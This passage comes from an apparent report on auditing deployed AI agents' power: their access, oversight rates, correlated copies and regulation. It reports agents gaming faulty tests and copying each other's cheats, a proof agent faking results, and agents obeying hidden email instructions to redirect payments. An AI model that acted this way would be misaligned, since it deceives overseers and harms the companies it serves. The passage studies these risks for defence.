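if either reviewer can approve, and q² if both must. At q = 1/2, these formulas give the Penrose measures of 3/4 and 1/4. But the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment let through 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands. Reviewers who behaved like them would raise the agent's power over such requests to 98% under the looser rule and 75% under the stricter one. The stricter rule would still help, but much less than its Penrose measure suggests.

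An auditor has to estimate q separately for bad requests because a high overall approval rate doesn't show how reviewers treat them. *The Banzhaf Power Index for Political Games* (Shenoy, 1982) presents a more general method, a version of the index that accounts for voters' ideologies. For payment reviewers, the equivalent of ideology might be a strong preference for speed.

Measures of formal power are still useful for designing a rule. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) treats oversight as a requirement that at least k agents be responsible whenever a harmful outcome occurs. It shows that if any redistribution of control over the decisions can meet this requirement, one that uses exactly k agents can too, and that a computer can find one efficiently. This guarantees that k participants have enough control to be responsible for the harm, but not that any of them will read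 the request.

### Influence through people

An agent can also get a person to do things it has no permission to do itself. If the company removes the agent's payment account, the agent can still recommend a payment to a manager. Suppose managers pay 30% of doubtful invoices when they see only the invoice, and 50% when the agent recommends payment. The recommendation then adds 20 percentage points to the probability of payment. To measure this effect, the company would have to choose at random which invoices come with a recommendation, because otherwise the agent might be recommending the more plausible ones.

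An agent can influence the manager through persuasion, by changing what the manager thinks about an invoice, or through reliance, when the manager may not think about the invoice at all. Anthropic's experiment is evidence of reliance, since the testers accepted most of the dangerous commands without hearing any argument for them. The agent's power there came from the testers' habits, so a model with no skill at persuasion would have had just as much.

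The experiment is closer to a deployment than a debate with a chatbot is, because the testers were doing a job and the dangerous request arrived among ordinary ones. But a payment request looks different from a shell command, and a manager may also rely on the agent to summarize an invoice, report the supplier's history and choose which requests to present as urgent. A laboratory test in which an AI system argues for a position leaves out this control over what the manager reads. An investigator could measure its effect by giving some managers the original documents and others only the agent's summary, then comparing how many false invoices each group pays.

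People influence agents too. Reporters persuaded the *Wall Street Journal*'s kiosk agent to give away its stock. They had no access to its accounts, but for a while they controlled how it used them. An agent that is easy to persuade therefore increases the power of anyone who can send it a message.

### Many copies of one model

The Penrose measure assumes that participants vote independently, which copies of one model may not do. If five people review cases and decide by majority, each person's vote is decisive when the other four split evenly. This happens in 6 of the 16 ways they can vote, so each person has a Penrose measure of 0.375. If the company replaces three of them with copies of one model that always vote alike, the model decides every case and the two remaining people have no power.

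Adding up the three copies' separate measures would give 1.125, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Felsenthal and Machover warn against such sums. In the 1958 Council, the separate measures of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125, but if the three countries had agreed always to vote together, their joint measure would have been 0.75. An auditor should treat copies that reliably agree as one participant and recalculate.

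Requiring two reviewers to approve a request also stops fewer dangerous requests when the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each of two independent reviewers rejects 13.6% of dangerous requests, together they stop 25%. If the reviewers are copies that always make the same mistakes, together they stop only 13.6%, the same as one reviewer alone.

The same problem arises between companies. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents built on one model, and each agent has a 1% chance of paying $20,000 to a certain false supplier. The expected number of bad payments is 10, or $200,000 in total, however the agents' errors are related. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from 10, is

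√(n p (1 − p) (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where n is the number of agents, p is the chance of error, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. With independent errors, the standard deviation is about 3 payments. With a correlation of just 0.1, it is about 32. With perfect correlation, there is a 99% chance that no company pays and a 1% chance that all of them do, for a total loss of $20 million. A test of one company's agent would find a 1% error rate in every case and would not reveal the difference.

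*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) predicts that a few companies and models will dominate, at least at first. A few actors may then, in effect, make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. The paper suggests this could concentrate power in small groups of people or move it away from humans entirely. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but they have no similar way to remove a model. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how strongly the decisions of deployed copies are correlated. Copies of one model may behave quite differently if they have different instructions, tools and customers.

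Correlated decisions also do not show that the copies are cooperating, since a thousand agents may make the same mistake without any contact. The correlation may mainly benefit someone who can steer all the copies, such as the developer that updates the model or an attacker who finds a message that deceives every copy.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that can see each other's work may also change each other's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

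Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault. It could cheat by writing code that recognized the test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

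In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. A third of these agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this mainly to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and without the sentence.

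Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The effect therefore depends on the model's propensities as well as its surroundings.

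Vaid's experiments support two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, or they may simply learn a working method from the record. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code shown was the same. But most agents still copied a cheat labelled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A reviewer that catches nearly every violation may therefore fail to stop violations from spreading if other agents can still read the rejected work.

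To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some of this cheating may have causes other than copying, because in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

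It is less clear whether the habit lasts. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

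Honest agents could resist the spread, but mainly before the cheat was accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied the cheat if it was unlabelled, and 82% if it was labelled as accepted in the record. In the large networks, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds if honest agents posted warnings, and 30% if they did not. Vaid also cites a case in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it spreading.

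The experiments were narrow. The first 14 used only GPT-5.6 Luna, all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases. They show that one agent's behaviour can strongly affect another's, but not how often this happens in companies. An audit that tests an agent alone may therefore greatly underestimate how often the agent will break a rule in a group.

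Evidence from less controlled settings is consistent with this. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that wrote mathematical proofs for an automatic checker. One agent found it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

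The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to interpret because the agents' message board may have attracted agents that were already inclined to misbehave, as well as influencing them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behaviour spread through the board, but notes that agents would probably have found it only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing which agents saw the cheat.

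Who can stop such a spread depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs the whole group can delete a bad entry from the shared record. In a marketplace, a company may need the operator's help to do this, and on the open internet perhaps nobody can remove the entry for everyone.

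### Measuring how much power people keep

Another way to assess an AI system's effect on power is to measure what the people around it can still do. How much they use AI is a poor measure of this. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, by the AI researcher David Krueger, points out that even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in an important sense. Krueger suggests combining usage figures with interviews and other studies of how people use AI in particular kinds of work.

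Krueger also suggests more direct signs of disempowerment. People may report it themselves, become less able to predict what a system will do, or approve its decisions without real scrutiny. To test for the last of these, Krueger proposes planting examples that overseers should flag, as Anthropic did. According to one reply to the proposal, this would catch many failures, though it is more likely to catch the kinds investigators expect. It would also miss cases where a reviewer recognizes a problem but the organization responds slowly, or does nothing because it fears liability. The company should therefore record whether the planted payment was stopped as well as whether the manager flagged it.

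Formal measures such as empowerment can mislead here. In Krueger's example, an AI system hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The person can take an enormous number of actions but isn't particularly empowered.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, address this by taking account of human error. Their measure of individual power, which counts the goals a person can attain, relies on a model of how that person and everyone else actually behave, including the AI system. Suppose each button leads to a different goal and a person presses the right one with probability

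e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where k is the number of buttons and β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3 and the measure's exponent ζ set to 2, four buttons give the person 1.6 bits of power, 19 buttons give 2.4 bits and 100 buttons give only 1.5 bits. Beyond about 19 buttons, mistakes cost the person more than the extra options add. Empowerment, which ignores such mistakes, would rise to 6.6 bits with 100 buttons.

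To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is each person's individual power in bits, the sum runs over all the people, and a larger ξ gives more weight to those with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2 bits. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, the score falls to about 0.9, although the individual figures still add up to 6. When two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing that last bit. Heitzig and Potham chose this property deliberately because they worry most about people losing their power. An investigator who cared only about the total would choose a different formula.

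The measure was designed as an objective for AI systems. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version by training a simulated robot to increase a person's power without telling it the person's goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way. The test used a small grid with one person, so it does not show that anyone could calculate the measure for a real organization.

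An AI system can also have a lot of power when the score for people is high. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI system doing research might increase people's power while gaining even more itself, because some of its findings would be useful only to the system. By their analysis, a robot that maximizes the measure would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them attain their goals. The score may therefore be high when people depend heavily on a system they can't remove.

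An investigator can reveal this dependence by calculating people's power with the system working and with it switched off. If the company's staff can reliably attain any of 32 outcomes with the agent but only four without it, they have 5 bits of power with the agent and 2 without. The 3-bit difference depends on the agent continuing to work as they wish. Heitzig and Potham suggest a related change to their objective, in which the AI system assumes a small chance that it will start acting at random or even reducing people's power.

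### Separating a system's power from its owner's

The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would track power among companies, governments, universities and civil society as AI develops. It builds on Dahl's idea that power is a relation between two actors. To describe a technology company's power over a university, it would record the company's resources, such as money and computing power, and how the company uses them, perhaps by funding research. It would also record which of the university's choices the company can affect, how much it changes the probability of each, what the company gives up to exert that influence, and what the university gives up if it resists.

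The proposal provides a framework but leaves the choice of indicators to panels of experts, who would answer repeated surveys until their answers settled. It is explicitly intended to measure the power of the actors who shape AI systems, not the power of the systems themselves. Equal power among these actors is not the goal, since governments should arguably have more power than companies to make regulations.

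Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, take the opposite approach and treat some advanced AI systems as actors in their own right, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They do so because AI systems screen job applicants, decide on loans and carry out trades with little human involvement, and nobody can fully attribute the results to any one person or organization. They do not claim that AI systems are conscious or should count as legal persons. They identify five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical.

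How much of the power belongs to the AI system depends partly on whether the organization using it understands its criteria and can change them. A bank that sets the criteria for loans and can change them at any time is using its own power through software. If the bank no longer understands the criteria or can't change them, more of the power lies with the system, or with the company that supplied it.

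The measures in this section therefore answer different questions:

| Measure | Whose power it describes |
|---|---|
| Banzhaf index and Penrose measure | Each participant's, under a given decision rule |
| Gelman and colleagues' measure | Each voter's, as people actually vote |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure | People's, given how the AI system and others behave |
| AI Power Disparity Index | Companies', governments' and other groups', over one another |

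An investigator can separate the agent's power from the company's by comparing how often an outcome occurs when the company wants it and when it does not. Suppose a payment goes through 99% of the time when the company orders it. When the company forbids the payment and the agent attempts it anyway, 10% of attempts get past the controls. The company's power over the payment is then 99 − 10 = 89 percentage points, and the agent can act against the company's wishes 10% of the time. If the staff stop checking and 60% of forbidden payments go through, the company's power falls to 39 points. The AI Power Disparity Index might count the agent among the company's resources in both cases.

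## What a power audit would require

A power audit assesses what one deployed system could bring about, so it needs facts that a test of the underlying model can't supply. An auditor has to know which credentials the system holds, how much it can spend, and whether the people who approve its requests ever reject one. There is no standard procedure for collecting all of this, but working methods exist for several parts.

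### Apollo's checklist

The nearest thing to a procedure is a checklist that Stix and colleagues wrote for Apollo Research. It helps people decide what an AI system should have access to before they deploy it, and it has three parts:

- Deployment context: The assessor decides whether the setting is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction would do severe harm and could spread faster than people could respond. Critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research are examples. The assessor also looks for ways that a failure could cascade into connected systems.
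- Affordances: For each one, the assessor asks whether the task requires it, lists the actions it makes possible, and limits it as far as is feasible.
- Permissions: The assessor cuts each permission to the minimum that the task requires, and weighs the benefits of anything broader against the loss of human oversight.

The assessor also considers whether a more capable system could manipulate its users into granting it more affordances or permissions. Stix and colleagues would reject a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

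A worked example applies the checklist to an AI system that manages a person's email. The proposed system can use the internet, the calendar and the user's files, and it can read, send and delete emails and download attachments. It doesn't need the internet to answer emails, and it doesn't need to delete messages to tidy the inbox, because it can archive them instead, which the user can undo. The assessor then narrows the remaining access, so that the system can attach files only from a folder that the user fills and can see only which times are free in the calendar. Each restriction makes the system a little less useful.

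Stix and colleagues recommend starting with access because researchers understand capabilities and propensities too poorly to base rules on them. Experts disagree about which capabilities would let a system escape human control and about what those capabilities consist of, for example whether a system would have to be able to copy itself. Nobody can say at what level a capability becomes dangerous, or how several moderate capabilities combine. A company can remove an agent's internet access without settling any of these questions.

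This argument is convincing for present systems, though Stix and colleagues expect it to weaken as companies lift some restrictions and more capable systems find ways around the rest.

The checklist is also a planning tool, so an auditor still has much to measure. It mostly considers permissions one at a time, but the worst outcome may require two or three together. The email example deliberately leaves out attackers who hide instructions in messages. It also suggests that the user could approve each email before the system sends it, but this gives little protection if the user approves nearly everything.

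### A purchasing agent

An audit that filled these gaps would have seven steps:

1. Fix the unit, which could be one agent, all copies of a model, or a whole company's systems.
2. List the unit's tools, credentials and budgets.
3. Compute what it can reach from there.
4. Test it in a faithful copy of its environment.
5. Measure how the people overseeing it actually behave.
6. Estimate the worst outcomes and how reversible they are.
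7. Decide which changes will trigger a new audit.

An invented company with 250 employees makes bicycle parts. Its AI purchasing agent watches stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes by email and places orders. It can place orders of up to $2,000 each without approval, up to a total of $10,000 each working day. The purchasing manager has to approve larger orders, which can't exceed $25,000. The agent has no payment tool. Every Friday, ordinary accounting software pays all invoices that match an order and a delivery, sending about $300,000 in total to the bank accounts listed in a supplier register.

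The company runs three copies of the agent, one for each factory, with a shared mailbox and a shared file of notes. The auditor treats the three as one unit because each copy can use whatever another finds, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The unit also includes the accounting software, which turns the agent's orders into payments with no person involved. It excludes the suppliers' sales agents. Reid and colleagues advise companies to identify where their own control ends, and this company doesn't control other firms' agents and can only test how its own agent responds to them. An audit of what would happen if the model had a flaw that affected every customer would have to treat all copies of the model as the unit, and only the developer could examine them all.

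Configuration files show that the agent can read and send email, read stock records, place orders and propose changes to the supplier register. They do not show everything its credentials give access to, so the auditor checks each credential with the system that accepts it. The credential for stock records also opens a shared drive of contracts. The agent doesn't need this drive for its work, so its access exceeds a minimum-access baseline like the one in SysAdmin.

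The auditor then traces what the agent can reach. Two suppliers, with whom the company has a total of $15,000 in credit, send password-reset messages for their websites to the agent's mailbox. The agent could reset the passwords and order goods there, bypassing the company's ordering system and its daily limit. The bank details in the register are better protected, because a finance clerk has to approve each change and does so only after phoning the supplier on the number in the register.

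Next, the auditor builds a copy of these systems with invented suppliers and a dummy bank. The copy uses the same model version, harness, instructions and permissions as the real deployment. Its realism can affect the audit's results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 benchmarks and found that the fidelity of the test environment systematically affected how safe agents appeared to be.

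In the copy, the auditor first tells the agent to waste as much money as it can, to learn what the agent could do if someone else took control of it. Suppose it reaches the daily limit in 19 of 20 runs and discovers the website route in 6. The auditor then gives the agent ordinary work mixed with 100 emails that contain hidden instructions, and the agent obeys the instructions in 3 of them. At that rate, an attacker who sent 50 such emails would have a 78% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

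To measure oversight, the auditor slips 40 unsuitable orders into the purchasing manager's queue over several weeks and cancels any approved ones before they reach a supplier. The manager approves 12, or 30%. With so few orders, the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%. The finance clerk rejects all 20 false bank details that the auditor plants, but the clerk's true approval rate could still be as high as 14%.

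The auditor can now estimate the worst outcomes. The purchasing manager reviews small orders every Monday, so the agent could waste $10,000 a day for five working days before anyone noticed. Adding the $15,000 of credit brings the total to $65,000. The company could recover most of this by cancelling orders and returning goods. Each larger order that the manager wrongly approved could add as much as $25,000.

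Stix and colleagues classify losses of control by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to interrupt). The bicycle company's worst case is a "deviation", the mildest of their three degrees and far below a national emergency. The two measures are still useful for a small company because they separate the size of a loss from the difficulty of stopping it.

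### One change of permission

Suppose suppliers complain that the company takes too long to register their new bank details. An administrator responds by letting the agent edit supplier records directly. This takes a minute and leaves the model unchanged.

An outsider who gets the agent to obey one email can now replace a supplier's account number, and on Friday the accounting software will send that supplier's money to the outsider. The agent could do the same to every supplier. When the auditor tells the agent to redirect payments in the copy, it succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, compared with none of 20 before the change. Suppliers usually ask about a missing payment within ten days, but by then a second Friday has passed, so the company could lose $600,000.

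| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Granted access | Mailbox, stock records, ordering system, proposing changes to supplier records | The same, but editing supplier records directly |
| Reachable access | Shared drive, two supplier websites | Also the destination of every supplier payment |
| Resources | $10,000 a day in small orders, $15,000 of credit | Also about $300,000 in payments each Friday |
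| Independence | A person approves larger orders and new bank details | A person approves only larger orders |
| Other actors | The clerk rejected 20 of 20 false bank details | Suppliers notice a missing payment within about ten days |
| Hidden instructions obeyed | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Greatest loss without anyone's approval | $65,000, mostly recoverable | $665,000, mostly unrecoverable |

Letting the agent edit suppliers' addresses and phone numbers but not their bank details would be unsafe, because the clerk checks new bank details by phoning the number in the register. The agent could change that number to a fraudster's and then propose new bank details, and the clerk would phone the fraudster to confirm them. Editing phone numbers looks harmless when an assessor considers it alone. This arrangement would be safe only if the clerk had a separate list of phone numbers that the agent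 couldn't change.

If the company audited the purchasing agent only once a year, the agent could run with a new permission for months before anyone examined the change. Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing a system at set intervals and also whenever its risks change, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one. The company should therefore reassess the purchasing agent whenever it gets a new model, harness, instruction, tool, credential or spending limit. It should also do so when conditions around the agent change, such as when a new purchasing manager starts or the bank begins processing payments faster.

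The auditor need not repeat the whole audit after every trigger. After a change of permission, the auditor can recompute the reachable access and the worst outcomes in an afternoon. A new model requires new tests in the copy, since it might find the website route in 20 of 20 runs instead of 6. A new manager requires new planted orders. The company can enforce the easiest of these checks by setting its settings software to block any wider permission until someone has recomputed the agent's reachable access.

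### Which steps have working methods

Most of the steps have a method that an auditor could use today, but each also has a gap:

| Step | What works now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the unit | Mapping which systems the company governs | Data on copies that other companies run |
| List tools, credentials and budgets | Configuration files, manifests, checks with each service | Rights that outside services do not document |
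| Compute reachable access | Graph search | Unknown software flaws and leaked passwords |
| Test in a copy | Sandboxes with simulated services | A standard for how faithful the copy must be |
| Measure oversight | Planted requests | Evidence on how people behave in an emergency |
| Estimate worst outcomes | Spending limits, balances, recovery times | Any proof that the list is complete |
| Set triggers | Automatic records of changes | Evidence on which changes matter most |

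Listing access, tracing reach and planting requests are the strongest steps. They rely on records and simple experiments, and an auditor can repeat them with similar results. Although no algorithm can compute reach correctly for every possible system, an auditor can use a simplified model for one company.

Testing in a copy is much weaker, because an agent may recognize the test and because simulated services, such as those in RepliBench, leave out much of the resistance an agent would meet in real ones. There is also no standard way to measure how much effort a given model needs for each step towards further access, and an auditor would need that measurement to predict the effect of an upgrade.

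Some outcomes are too dangerous to test even in a copy. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing the system on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the load that would break a beam without breaking it. They add that engineers can do this because they know which properties of the beam matter. AI researchers do not yet know which features of a harmless task would have to match those of the dangerous one.

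Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game those benchmarks. This objection applies fully to the parts of an audit that depend on the system's propensities, but much less to the parts that concern access, since an auditor can establish that a credential opens the supplier register without knowing anything about the model's propensities. This is a further reason to follow Stix and colleagues in starting with access. As models improve, however, the objection increasingly applies to access too, because a list of access routes is complete only if the model can't discover new ones.

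### One score or several measures

A regulator supervising 10,000 deployments could not study 10,000 tables like the one above, and would probably prefer a single score for each. Scores let regulators compare systems, follow them over time and set thresholds. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have scored the world's largest banks on their size, their connections to other financial institutions, how hard they would be to replace, their complexity and their cross-border business. Banks with higher scores have to hold more capital, which gives them a reason to lower their scores.

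The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would also regulate by one number, the risk that a company's AI development poses to human survival. Independent assessors would estimate this risk, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. This number at least has a clear meaning. A company that stayed at that maximum for a year would incur a total risk of about 11%. The AI Futures Project thinks this is probably the ideal system but accepts that it needs more preparation and may be hard to run well. Cotra's doubts apply here too, since she thinks it is hard to set a confident upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead. If two competent assessors could reach 0.1% and 5% from the same evidence, whether a company met a 1% threshold would depend on which of them assessed it.

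A more basic problem is that a score built from capability tests has no meaningful unit. A model that solves 60% of a set of problems is not one and a half times as capable as a model that solves 40%, and going from 40% to 50% may take far more or far less progress than going from 80% to 90%. Indexes that combine many benchmarks place models along a scale, but the distances between them depend on a statistical assumption about how ability turns into scores. Such an index can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Bank regulators have an easier task because most of what they score can be measured in money.

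Combining components into one score requires weights, and these can hide a dangerous component. Suppose an assessor scores the purchasing agent from 0 to 10 on granted access, reachable access, resources, independence and the weakness of outside resistance. Before the change it gets 3, 3, 2, 4 and 3, an average of 3.0. If the new permission raises only its reachable access, from 3 to 9, the average rises to 4.2, still below that of an agent with a moderate 5 on everything. A regulator who investigated every agent with a score of 5 or more would examine the moderate agent but not the purchasing agent, which can redirect $600,000. If reachable access counted for half the total and the other four components shared the rest equally, the purchasing agent would score 6.0 and rank above the moderate agent, even though neither agent had changed.

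One reason to multiply the components is that an agent with no access has almost no power, however capable it is. But multiplication makes sense only on scales with a true zero, and a score of zero on a benchmark rarely means that a model has none of the ability being tested.

Tests of agents' safety are no easier to combine. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and measured how well the four rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. The result was 0.10, so an average of the four benchmarks would depend heavily on which ones the assessor had chosen. Four benchmarks are too few to show that agents have no general tendency to be safe, and some disagreement was to be expected because the benchmarks covered different risks.

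The alternative is a profile, which reports each measure separately in its own unit: dollars, days until someone notices, or the share of bad requests that people approve. Voudouris and colleagues want AI measurements to use external quantities like these. The company can also see from a profile what to fix, for example that it should protect the phone numbers in its register, which it could not learn from an average of 4.2.

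Profiles can't rank every pair of agents, such as one that could lose more money and another that could leak more medical records. A regulator can still set a separate limit for each measure. For example, a rule might forbid any deployment in which an agent could cause an unrecoverable loss of more than $100,000 without a person's approval. The purchasing agent would meet this rule before the change and break it afterwards, whatever its other results. Separate limits seem better for decisions about particular deployments. A single score could still help a regulator decide which deployments to look at first, as long as a very high result on any one measure was enough to prompt an investigation.

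### What auditors need

An auditor of the purchasing agent needs the agent's logs, to see which tools it used and what the systems returned. The auditor needs the permission records just as much, to see who widened the agent's access and when. The auditor also needs to test the exact version of the model that the company uses. At an AI developer, nobody outside may have seen that version, because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them.

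Developers have begun to allow this. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment and a workspace. It also cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

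Anthropic agrees that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. It also wants them to be independent, which in its view rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR fails this requirement in other ways. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with people from AI laboratories. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to accountants' standards. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

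METR's later work gives some support to each side. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR would have had little reason to publish that second judgment if it were merely protecting its host.

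Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Readers know that important evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

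This conflict would be sharper in a power audit, because a map of reachable access can also be used to plan an attack. A thief could learn from the bicycle company's map which mailbox to write to, which field to change and on which day the money leaves. Auditors are obvious targets for anyone who wants such maps. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to get at internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and has since spent more on security.

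One solution is for auditors to work on the company's own machines and leave the map there, as embedded evaluators can. They would publish the size of the worst outcomes, the share of planted requests that people approved and the number of open routes, but not the routes themselves. A second auditor could repeat the work inside the company to check the first. Outsiders would still have to trust both auditors, but would no longer depend on one auditor's judgement.

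An auditor needs authority as well as access, because finding that an agent can redirect $600,000 achieves little if the administrator can ignore the finding. In a company of 250 people, the auditor could report to the finance director instead of the department that runs the agent. An AI developer's auditors may need legal powers, because the developer's most senior managers may be the people who want to go ahead.

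### What laws and company reports already cover

Existing rules cover parts of an audit, but they apply to the companies that develop advanced models. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. As Stix and colleagues explain, the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which developers must assess and mitigate. It also lists affordances, such as access to tools and computing power, as a source of risk separate from capabilities and propensities, and it counts the level of human oversight as a factor. A developer that follows the Code therefore has to consider access, but mainly in general terms, because it can't know what each customer will connect to its model.

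California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, deals more directly with internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state. Stix and colleagues add that the law counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers have to report. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic proposes adding regular reports on a developer's overall risk and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

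Anthropic's risk reports show how extensive such disclosure can be. METR reviewed the section on automated research, in which a company's models help build their successors. Measuring how much the models speed up this work comes closer to measuring effective power than a benchmark does, because it reflects what they achieve with the tools and computing power they actually have. To audit these agents' power, METR would also have to establish which machines the agents could reach, how much computing power they could use without approval, and who could stop them.

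Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he described their job as checking that a company keeps to its safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess whether its models and training methods are aligned. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objected to this comparison because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

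In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly answers that objection by calling for legislation based on five principles: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of progress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. The government could block internal use as well as public release. Every frontier developer would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.

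These evaluators would be well placed to do a power audit of a developer's internal agents, which may have access to valuable model weights and very large amounts of computing power. But under the proposal they would not have to map what the agents can reach, and their access to a company's safety practices might not include its permission records. A law based on the proposal would be more useful if it named those records.

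Frontier developers may have outside auditors before any such law passes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

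None of these measures would require the bicycle company to audit its purchasing agent. The model's developer may have tested the model thoroughly and opened its offices to evaluators, but the developer cannot see the supplier register or the Friday payments. An administrator at the bicycle company could still let the agent edit bank details without anyone outside knowing. The company's bank and insurer would bear some of the consequences, and they could ask to see an audit before agreeing to cover the loss.
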